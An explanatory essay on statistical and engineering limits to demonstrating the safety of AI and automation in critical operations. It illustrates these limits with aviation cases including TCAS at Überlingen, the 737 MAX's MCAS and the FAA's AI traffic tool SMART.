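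Failure of the AI during a run needs a separate test, because a crew that starts without the AI has time to prepare. In a simulator, the assessor can make the AI stop, recommend a plausible but wrong step, or fail to mention a critical change. The test should record how long the crew takes to notice, whether they identify the cause and whether they recover in time. Nobody should warn the crew beforehand. Each crew's first failure is the most informative, because afterwards they will expect another, so the evidence is slow to collect. If 20 crews each face one surprise failure and all recover, the true share of crews that would not recover could still be as high as 14 percent.

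## What testing can and cannot show before deployment

Even if all 20 crews in a test recover from a surprise failure, as many as one in seven crews overall might not. The same arithmetic applies to software tests. The best result a test can produce is failure-free operation, which is a period of testing or service without a failure. How strong that evidence is depends on how rare failures are supposed to be.

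### Three divided by the rate

Suppose that an AI fails in a proportion p of runs, and that runs are independent of one another. The chance that it completes n runs without failing is:

> (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A useful test should rarely pass an AI that fails more often than the operator can tolerate. Setting the chance of passing at 5 percent gives pn ≈ 3, so:

> failure-free runs for 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ p

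Here, 95 percent confidence means that an AI with a failure rate above p would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that an AI that passes has a 95 percent chance of having a failure rate of p or less, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe about the AI before the test.

The table applies the rule to the invented operation. The last two rows count the AI's dangerous errors instead of accidents. They use the earlier limits for reviewers who stop 85 or 99 percent of those errors.

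| What the test must rule out | Highest tolerable rate | Failure-free runs | Time for the whole operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accidents that kill 100 | 1.5 per 100 million | 200 million | 20 years |
| New accidents that kill 1,000 | 1.5 per billion | 2 billion | 200 years |
| Dangerous errors, reviewers stop 85% | 1 per 10 million | 30 million | 3 years |
| Dangerous errors, reviewers stop 99% | 1.5 per million | 2 million | 10 weeks |

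Ten weeks is feasible only if somebody can recognise every dangerous error, including those that caused no harm. The operator also has to show that reviewers stop 99 percent of these errors. By the same rule, reviewers would have to catch about 300 planted errors without a miss, and even then they may become less careful later.

An AI that meets the limit can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is half the tolerable one, it has a 22 percent chance of completing the required runs without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance, its rate must be about 28 times lower than the limit. One failure raises the total number of runs required from 3 ÷ p to about 4.7 ÷ p, or 316 million for the first row.

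### A billion hours

*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains where aviation's requirement of a billion hours between failures comes from. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about 10 million flight-hours. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures and none should happen in the life of the fleet, each can occur no more than about once in a billion hours.

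The 114,000 years of testing mentioned earlier comes from this requirement, and reaching 95 percent confidence would take three times as long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), considers a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, ten copies running side by side would take an average of 114,155 years to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would still take 114 years.

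The computer scientists Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem from the other end and asked what a period without failure implies about the future. If software has run for t₀ hours without failing, they give its chance of running for another t hours without failing as:

> t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a system that has run for a billion hours without failure has only an even chance of running for a billion more without one. If an AI in the invented operation causes no accidents in its first year, its chance of causing none in the next 20 is about 5 percent under the formula.

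The result assumes an observer who starts out ignorant and treats every possible failure rate as equally likely. This assumption is pessimistic because most of those rates are very high. A prior belief that gives more weight to lower rates can raise the chance from 50 to 71 percent. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a different way of representing ignorance can't make up a difference of several orders of magnitude. Someone who tests for a thousand hours and wants to claim a typical time to failure of a million hours must essentially have believed the claim before the test began.

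### Finding faults and testing faster

Testing also reveals faults, and removing them should make the software more reliable. But common faults appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

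They found one exception, a system that receives one input a day and that engineers can test at a tenth of a second per input. About 16 months of testing could show that such a system meets the aviation target. Flight controls need ten or more inputs a second, so this did little to help aircraft designers in 1993. But an AI that makes one recommendation per run is much closer to the exception. Testing 200 million cases at a tenth of a second each would take one computer 231 days, or a thousand computers less than six hours.

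Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence in the results then depends on the software that generates the test cases and on the "oracle", which decides whether each answer was right. If the simulator never puts ice on a sensor, 200 million runs provide no evidence about how the system handles ice. If the oracle accepts a dangerous answer, the test counts it as a success.

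In the review, Littlewood and Strigini also say that their 1993 paper set no fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, although other writers had credited it with one, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. What an assessor can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget, and a reactor protection system that might need only a few lines of code has little in common with air traffic control. Rushby also puts the practical limit of random testing at about one in 10,000, but that figure reflects how much testing people can usually do, and an operation with millions of recorded runs can do more.

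When the evidence falls short, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest options: deploy with limited confidence, don't deploy, or set a less strict requirement and defend it openly as a decision about acceptable risk. They object to claiming more than the technical evidence supports.

### Why AI is harder to test than ordinary software

Nobody could test some aircraft software for long enough to confirm its failure rate, so regulators approve it by checking how engineers developed it. Under the standard that Rushby describes, software whose failure could destroy an aircraft has to meet 66 objectives, which correspond to a failure rate of roughly one in a billion per hour. The next level down has 65 objectives and a rate of roughly one in 10 million, and the level below that has 57 and a rate of roughly one in 100,000. Rushby asks how eight more objectives could make software a hundred times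 more reliable, and how one more could make it a hundred times more reliable again.

Nobody has a good way to demonstrate the failure rate of aircraft software before deployment, yet its safety record is excellent. According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), no accident to a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. The failures came from requirements that were wrong or incomplete. So a failure rate can be low even if nobody can demonstrate it in advance. But the assurance process compares software with a written specification, and an AI that learns from examples doesn't have a complete one.

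The National Academies observe that in machine learning, data take the place of a specification, and that no data set covers every combination of inputs. One image classifier distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. Testing it on other pictures of bears in snow would not have revealed the problem. Engineers can inspect ordinary code for such a rule, but they have little detailed understanding of how a large neural network reaches its answers. They are left with methods such as random tests and deliberate attempts to provoke failures, which Bloomfield and Rushby say provide very low confidence.

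Test results also depend on the mix of cases. Suppose an AI fails once in 10 million ordinary runs but once in 100,000 difficult ones. If one run in 1,000 is difficult, it fails about 1.1 times per 10 million runs overall. If a new route or a change in the weather makes one run in 20 difficult, the same software fails about six times per 10 million. The National Academies give the example of a medical system trained on a university hospital's patients and then used at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural people.

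*CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a separate failure rate for each kind of situation, so that an operator could recalculate the overall rate when the mix of situations changes. This requires enough data on every kind of situation, but the dangerous ones are usually rare. Evidence from one setting may be worth much less in another, even if the new setting looks easier. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which an assessor is 90 percent confident that a driverless car is at least as safe in summer as in winter. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones.

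Model updates weaken the evidence most. Even a small repair to ordinary software can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. Retraining an AI may change its behaviour on any input. If a supplier replaces the model every three months, each version completes at most 2.5 million runs in the invented operation. Even if none of those runs failed, they would rule out only failure rates above 1.2 per million, 80 times the break-even rate.

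### What consistency scores measure

AI developers mostly report accuracy on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) designed one to measure how dependably a model can do easy things. In *Humanity's First Exam*, they gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

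On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 86 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Each could solve every family at least some of the time, so the failures came more from inconsistency than from lack of ability. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

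Part of the drop is expected whenever a task has several steps. Something that works 97 percent of the time, independently on each try, works four times in a row 89 percent of the time. For an operator, this means a tool that reads a display correctly once may misread it on the next run.

The researchers kept only starting questions that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong, so the test contains far more traps than ordinary work does. The 86 percent figure is therefore not an operating success rate. Estimating the failure rate in real use requires test cases that appear as often as they do in operation. Each question is also a single exchange, whereas an AI in a control room may work through a long sequence in which an early mistake affects later steps.

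A wrong answer does not always cause an accident, since it may be harmless or a person may catch it. A model can also be perfectly consistent and still get the same dangerous case wrong every time.

Even if the 544 questions were a random sample of real work, a model that answered them all correctly could still have an error rate of one in 180, thousands of times higher than the least strict limit in the table. Benchmarks are more useful for ruling a model out. If a model misreads a simple picture of the operator's own instruments, the operator doesn't need 200 million runs to know that it isn't ready to read them unaided.

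### Adding what people already know

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it, and Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with test results. This normally requires a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could defend one in detail. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the parts they can justify and assumes the worst about the rest.

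Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to driverless cars. Let p be the highest tolerable rate and ε a much lower rate that the engineers were aiming for. The assessor supplies one belief, θ, which is the probability that the system has reached the engineers' target. In the worst case, the remaining probability sits just above p, where a bad system is hardest to distinguish from a good one. Solving their result for 95 percent confidence after a test without failures gives:

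> failure-free runs needed ≈ ln[19(1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (p − ε)

In the invented operation, with a target one hundredth of the break-even rate, the requirement is:

| Belief before the test that the AI meets the target | Failure-free runs | Time for the whole operation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 346 million | 35 years |
| 50% | 198 million | 20 years |
| 90% | 50 million | 5 years |
| 95% | none | none |

By the standard calculation, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the death rate of human drivers. Zhao and colleagues get 69 million miles if the prior belief that the cars match this rate is 90 percent, and 476 million if it is 10 percent.

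The last row of the table shows how much the answer depends on the prior belief. An assessor might base that belief on the record of similar products, but a new kind of AI has no such record. Even when a record exists, Littlewood and Strigini calculated that it supports only limited confidence. If all of n earlier products succeeded and the assessor began with no opinion, the next one has an (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) chance of success. Nine successes out of nine therefore justify 91 percent confidence, provided the products are similar and somebody has established that all nine were safe enough.

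Conservative assumptions can greatly increase the amount of testing required. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) compare a conventional prior, which requires 4,602 failure-free demands, with the conservative method, which requires about 40,000 to 50,000. If a failure occurs, some priors rule out approval however long the software then runs without another.

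The method can also use evidence from the old version of a system to assess an updated one, if there is good reason to think that the new version is no worse. After 69 million failure-free miles with the old version, Zhao and colleagues require another 19 million with the new one if the assessor is 99 percent confident that it is no worse. At 80 percent confidence, they require about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor no longer has a direct belief that the car meets the engineers' target, only a doubtful comparison with the old version. A supplier's assurance that the latest model is "better overall" would not justify 99 percent confidence.

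In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that failure logs that don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. An operator should therefore record the type of each failure from the first day of testing.

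### Concentrating on rare events

In random testing, nearly all runs involve nothing difficult. Targeted simulation, often by a method called importance sampling, makes dangerous conditions common and then corrects for their actual rarity. Suppose ice affects a sensor in one run in 100,000. A million random runs would include about ten such cases. A tester who simulates ice in every run needs only 2,000 failure-free runs to show that failures in ice stay below the break-even rate, since 3/2,000 × 1/100,000 is 1.5 per 100 million.

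The allowance has to be split among all the dangerous conditions. With 100 equally rare ones, each needs 200,000 runs, or 20 million in total, which a computer can still do easily. This saves a very large number of runs, but only for the conditions on the list. An event that nobody thought of is not simulated, and if ice is ten times as common as the tester assumed, it will cause ten times as many accidents as predicted.

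The simulated world also has to react realistically. Salako and Muhammad describe this difficulty for a monitor that can brake a driverless car. If the car brakes and no accident follows, the recording doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Testers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, including how other drivers would have behaved. An AI that advises controllers creates the same problem, because its advice changes the traffic that testers use to evaluate it.

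### Proofs and guards

A mathematical proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, so it can rule out failures too rare for any test to reveal. But Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that proofs may contain mistakes, and that they apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

The first weakness has shrunk a great deal, because computers can now check very long proofs line by line. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2026 formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in Lean, a language made for such checking. The second weakness remains, and for a large network it is also unclear what to prove. The National Academies point out that nobody knows how to state formally that an image contains a car. They add that existing methods can certify resistance to certain small changes in the input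 but don't scale to large networks.

Engineers can instead check the AI's output with a small program that can be proved correct. In the driverless-car design that Salako and Muhammad use, one channel proposes an action, a second checks it, and a third takes over with a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the check fails. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a checker a guard and recommend it where checking an answer is easier than producing one. A reactor's protection system, for example, can check whether the core is within safe limits using only a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity.

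A guard also permits a multiplication that shared failures rule out for two AI models. A simple guard may have no faults at all, and the assessor can estimate the probability that it has any. Rushby explains that this probability can be multiplied by the failure rate of the main system:

> rate of unsafe actions ≤ AI's rate of dangerous errors × probability that the guard is imperfect

If there is a one-in-20 chance that the guard is imperfect, the AI in the invented operation may make up to three dangerous errors per 10 million runs. Showing that it meets this limit requires 10 million runs without a failure, which takes one year instead of 20. If the chance is one in 1,000, the AI may make up to 1.5 dangerous errors per 100,000 runs, and the test takes about a week. Such confidence in the guard would need strong evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording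 how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

The product is also an average over two different outcomes. In the one-in-1,000 case, the guard is almost certainly perfect and the AI causes no accidents of the kind it covers. But if the guard is useless, the AI could cause up to 150 accidents a year. The operator would presumably withdraw the AI after the first few accidents, so the tail risk depends on how quickly the operator could do so.

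A guard works only if its rules are correct, and Rushby considers wrong requirements the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. It also needs a safe action to fall back on, and it is much better at blocking a bad command than at detecting a missing one. A guard could stop an AI from directing two aircraft too close together, but it wouldn't issue a warning that the AI had failed to give, or block an instruction that was within the limits yet wrong for that flight.

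## Deployments in aviation: collision warnings, the 737 MAX and the FAA's SMART tool

For decades, airliners have carried devices that work a little like such a guard. They detect rising ground and nearby aircraft independently of the crew, and sound a warning when the plane is in danger of hitting something. These devices and the flight-control software behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 are conventional automation, which follows rules written by engineers. Neither case involves AI, but both have long records and thorough investigations. The FAA's SMART tool does use AI, but it has been in service only since September 2026.

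### Terrain warnings

In a controlled flight into terrain, a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually in cloud or darkness, without realising how close the ground is. By a commonly quoted count, large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal accidents of this kind a year before warning devices existed, and two a year by the mid-1970s. A timely warning could in principle have prevented nearly all of them, so there was considerable room to improve safety.

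In December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 hit a ridge while approaching Washington Dulles, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA ordered airlines to install ground proximity warning systems within about a year. The early devices measured the height directly below the aircraft, so they gave little warning of a steep slope ahead. When an American Airlines flight approached a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the warning came about 12 seconds before impact, and 159 people died. A newer version, which US airlines had to install by 2005, compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can warn pilots up to a minute ahead.

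In Airbus's accident statistics, the generation of jets that introduced these warnings had about 85 percent fewer fatal accidents of this kind per flight than the generation before it. Those jets also had electronic map displays and better navigation, so the reduction can't be attributed to the warnings alone.

The FAA had little operating experience with the devices when it made them compulsory, and the early ones produced many false alarms. The false alarms did less damage than they might have because crews respond to a warning by climbing, and a needless climb is rarely dangerous when the sky above is usually empty.

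False alarms can still lead to deaths if people stop believing real warnings. In 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight hit Mount Salak in Indonesia, killing all 45 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that the first terrain warning had sounded 38 seconds before impact. The captain assumed that the map was wrong and switched the system off. In simulator tests, the investigators found that a crew could have avoided the mountain by starting to climb within 24 seconds of the first warning.

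### Collision warnings

The standard device for preventing mid-air collisions is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It exchanges radio signals with other aircraft and estimates the time until their closest approach. It first alerts the crew to the traffic. If the danger continues, it instructs them to climb or descend, coordinating with the other aircraft's unit so that one climbs and the other descends.

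Congress required the collision warning system TCAS on US airliners after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. Mid-air collisions were already very rare, but a single one could kill hundreds of people. In 1996, two aircraft without TCAS collided near Delhi and 349 people died. Most of the expected harm that TCAS could prevent was therefore tail risk.

Safety studies estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of three to five, after counting the collisions it causes. This means it prevents two to four collisions for each one that still happens.

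The FAA knew before the requirement took effect that TCAS would cause some near collisions. In its booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011), it acknowledges that this will happen, for example when another aircraft reports the wrong altitude or manoeuvres abruptly. The FAA had also tried the equipment in service in the early 1980s, when two Piedmont Airlines jets carried prototypes on about 900 hours of scheduled flights. Observers in the cockpit monitored the displays, which the pilots could not see. This was an early form of shadow operation, in which a system runs on live data but nobody acts on its output.

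The shadow flights couldn't show how pilots would respond to commands. In a 2007 article, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory examined radar records of encounters near Boston in which TCAS had commanded a climb. Only 13 percent of pilots responded as quickly and strongly as the designers had assumed, and 24 percent moved in the opposite direction. Many may have had the other aircraft in sight and judged the command unnecessary, but the system's coordination works only if both crews follow their commands.

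TCAS also gives no climb or descent commands below about 1,000 feet, because a command to descend so close to the ground could be fatal. In January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided at about 300 feet while the jet was landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. TCAS had given the jet's crew a traffic alert about 20 seconds earlier, but no command to climb or descend.

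### Opposite orders at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany on paths that crossed near Überlingen. One was a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 69 people, most of them schoolchildren, and the other was a DHL Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict alert on the controller's screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't reach Zurich by phone.

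The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic alert |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller again tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller is busy with another aircraft |

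The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided just below 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

Either TCAS or the controller alone would probably have prevented the collision. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. Without TCAS, the Boeing would presumably have stayed at 36,000 feet and passed about 1,100 feet above the descending Tupolev. The controller's instruction came too late to restore the required separation, but it would still have avoided a collision. Adding TCAS created a new failure mode, because a crew could now receive opposite orders from the system and the controller.

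The BFU found that the rules for resolving conflicts between TCAS and air traffic control were incomplete and partly contradictory. Western crews generally learned to follow TCAS, while the Tupolev's operating manual described it as an addition to air traffic control, so each crew had some reason for its actions.

The danger was already clear in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board came within roughly 135 metres of each other. One crew had followed a controller's order to descend instead of a TCAS command to climb. The pilots avoided a collision by sight, but the sudden manoeuvre injured about 100 people. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation rules, did not explicitly give TCAS commands priority over controllers' orders until late 2003, after Überlingen. Engineers later improved the software's ability to reverse its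 commands when one aircraft does the opposite of what the software predicts.

If the estimates of TCAS's benefit are even roughly right, it has prevented far more collisions than it has caused. But 71 people died in a collision that might have been prevented by a sentence in the operating rules saying whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflict. Before first using an AI that recommends actions, an operator should write an equivalent rule and make sure that everyone who might give or receive an order has learned it.

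### The 737 MAX and its flight-control software

The 737 MAX entered airline service in May 2017 as the successor to the 737 Next Generation, one of the safest airliners in the world, so any new system could remove little accident risk. The MAX's larger engines used about 14 percent less fuel but sat further forward and higher on the wing. At high angles of attack, they produced lift that made the nose easier to raise than certification rules allowed. Boeing added a new system to correct this, not to reduce accident risk.

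Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. It made the MAX handle more like its predecessor, which helped Boeing persuade regulators that existing 737 pilots needed no simulator training. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if simulator training was required. The benefits were lower fuel and training costs, and compliance with a handling rule that matters mostly in unusual manoeuvres.

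MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle at which the wings meet the air. The aircraft had two, but the software read only one on any flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading while the crew was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the tail for up to about ten seconds. When the pilot corrected this with the electric trim switches, the software waited five seconds and moved the tail again.

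The original MCAS design could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees and required a high g-force as a second condition for activating. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation and dropped the g-force condition. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had received information about these changes in fragments, through separate groups. Boeing had presented MCAS as an extension of an existing trim function, which illustrates Downer's point that nobody can define a light modification exactly.

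### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to respond if MCAS activated wrongly. It assumed they would recognise the problem within about a second and begin correcting it within another three. Boeing classified the failure as "major" in normal flight, a category for failures that increase the crew's workload but are far from catastrophic.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that assumption in a September 2019 report. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but had not reproduced the other effects of a failed sensor. In both accidents, the same bad reading made one control column shake, as it does before a stall, and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of these warnings mattered most.

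A single sensor fault triggered the dangerous movement and also made the pilots less likely to correct it, so Boeing couldn't treat them as an independent safeguard. The pilots also didn't know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual with the FAA's agreement. That made the activations a particularly severe automation surprise. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had judged the result catastrophic.

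Investigators documented three flights on which a false reading activated MCAS, and everyone on board died on two of them. Boeing was wrong about the severity of such a failure, but arguably not about its frequency. Aviation rules allow a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight-hours. The three activations occurred in at least 500,000 flights before the grounding. Even if each flight had lasted only an hour, that would be about one activation in 170,000 hours, which is within the allowance.

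### Two crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators found that a replacement sensor had been reading about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the night before. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim and landed safely, but their maintenance report left out important details, including that they had switched off the trim.

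The FAA then told pilots how to recognise and stop the movement. It also estimated that, without a software fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, even if 99 in 100 crews responded correctly within ten seconds. Regulators let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

Less than five months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. The crew had switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air, and when they switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB and the BEA agreed that it had played a central role, but objected that the final report paid too little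 attention to the crew's actions, such as leaving the engines at take-off thrust.

The 737 MAX had completed an estimated 500,000 to 650,000 flights when regulators grounded it. It had two fatal crashes in that time, a rate of 3.1 to 4.0 per million flights. The rate for the 737 Next Generation was about 0.08 per million, according to Boeing's statistics, so the MAX's rate was roughly 40 to 50 times higher. In the invented operation, the MAX's rate would mean more than 30 accidents a year instead of one.

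Chance is a poor explanation for the MAX's two fatal crashes, even though two is a small number. With two crashes in 650,000 flights, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 11 per million flights, and even the lowest value is nearly five times the Next Generation's rate. If the MAX had been as safe as the Next Generation, it would have had a 5 percent chance of at least one fatal crash in that many flights and about one chance in 750 of two or more.

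The MAX flew for 17 months without a fatal accident before its first crash. That record was very weak evidence that it was as safe as the older model, because showing this would have taken about 37 million flights without a fatal crash. The useful evidence was in the design, where an engineer could have found the problem without any flight data by asking what would happen if the one sensor failed.

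The repaired version of MCAS also shows that little of the benefit depended on the dangerous design. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding, and required simulator training for pilots.

### SMART, an AI tool for planning traffic

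The FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) tool deals with delays rather than collisions. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed capacity and to suggest different routes or departure times. The "conflicts" it predicts are mostly between flights competing for the same runway or stretch of airspace, and it often predicts them hours before any of the flights take off.

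The FAA awarded the contract, worth $875 million over 12 years, to Air Space Intelligence in June 2026. It also covers a new data system for the FAA's command centre. Announcing the contract in *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the agency called the existing airspace "very safe" and listed fewer delays, better traffic flow and more capacity as the aims. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford similarly said in an interview for OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that controllers keep the airspace safe but that the system is "woefully unorganized".

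SMART began operating on 21 September 2026, for flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. According to FLYING, the FAA planned to focus at first on airspace at 24,000 feet and above. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route* (Pope, 2026), FAA specialists in Washington review the tool's output and send recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them to the facilities that handle the affected airspace. Local managers decide whether to act, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

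On 10 November, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 en route centres, the facilities that control aircraft between airports. It reported that the tool had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight.

### How much the 180 reroutings are worth

US airlines reported costs of $100.76 a minute for 2024, so the 1,800 minutes saved are worth about $181,000. The contract costs an average of about $200,000 a day. This comparison is unfair to SMART because it sets a limited trial in one region against a contract that pays for more than the tool. To cover the contract's whole cost at ten minutes saved per flight, SMART would have to improve about 200 flights a day, or nine per en route centre, which seems easily achievable for a national system.

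However, the reported saving has no comparison group. Traffic managers rerouted flights around storms and congestion long before SMART, and they might have moved some of these 180 flights without it. A route that saves one flight ten minutes may also delay another. The FAA could check for both problems by comparing total delay on similar days with and without the tool's recommendations.

The size of the benefit also affects how much added risk would be acceptable. Suppose SMART eventually saves ten minutes on each of 1,000 flights a day. After subtracting the cost of the contract, that would be worth about $295 million a year, or as much as preventing 21 deaths at the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. One additional crash every five years that killed 100 people would roughly cancel this benefit.

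### Could SMART make flying safer or more dangerous?

SMART might prevent some accidents indirectly. Bedford expects it to reduce controllers' workload, and a controller with fewer aircraft to handle has more time to notice a mistake. Nobody has published an estimate of how many accidents this would prevent, and the number is probably small. Two accidents have driven the US modernisation effort: the January 2025 collision over the Potomac and a March 2026 crash at LaGuardia Airport in New York, where a landing jet hit a fire truck that had clearance to cross the runway. A tool that plans high-altitude routes would have had little direct effect on either.

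A bad recommendation from SMART is also much less dangerous than a bad command from MCAS. Several people review it before anyone acts on it, and if it sends too many aircraft into one area, controllers can slow them, turn them or refuse more traffic, so very few errors should end in an accident. But the reviewers may all be looking at the same forecast. If the tool underestimates a storm, the specialist in Washington and the manager at the local centre could both make the same mistake and approve the route.

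In the worst case, one faulty model or data feed could overload several sectors on the same afternoon, when controllers have the least spare capacity to fix the problem. Staff could also lose the ability to plan traffic without the tool, which they would need during an outage.

The largest effect on safety may come from how the FAA uses any capacity SMART frees. The agency's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, lists making room for new airlines, cargo operators and "advanced air mobility" aircraft among the benefits. If SMART spreads the same traffic more evenly, controllers gain some margin, but extra flights could use it up.

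### What safety evidence the FAA has published

The contract announcement and the fact sheet contain no test results, error rates or safety assessment. The FAA may have them, because agencies often keep such documents internal. But an outsider can't tell whether anyone tested the tool with missing data or in severe weather, or measured how often its recommendations were bad.

More than two dozen lawmakers asked about this in a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026), and called for a pause until they had answers. They asked whether the FAA had completed its usual safety risk assessment, whether it had skipped review steps to meet the launch date, how it had checked the accuracy of the AI models, and whether controllers could override a recommendation after local managers had accepted it. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into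 air traffic control*, quotes the New York Times as saying that controllers can "heed or ignore" the recommendations, but in the review process the managers decide.

The lawmakers had heard that some frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. They asked what consultation the FAA had held with the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, and whether the FAA had met its bargaining obligations. Their questions don't establish whether the union supported or opposed the tool. Controllers' experience would be valuable evidence in either case, because they would be the first to notice if the new routes made their sectors harder to manage.

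After three months of almost weekly meetings, airlines also didn't know whether controllers would use the AI themselves or whether airline staff needed training, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool panicked* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. Their alarm eased when officials explained that the first use would be limited. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a conversation with Bedford also partly reassured Don Beyer of Virginia, a sceptical lawmaker. Beyer still helped lead the call for a pause a week later.

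The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment, and Bedford had said the same. The 90 days would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA announced the national extension on day 50. In September, Kavi and Demirjian (2026) had reported in *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports* that national deployment was expected by 2028. Ryan (2026) points out in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the November announcement did not answer the questions about testing and training.

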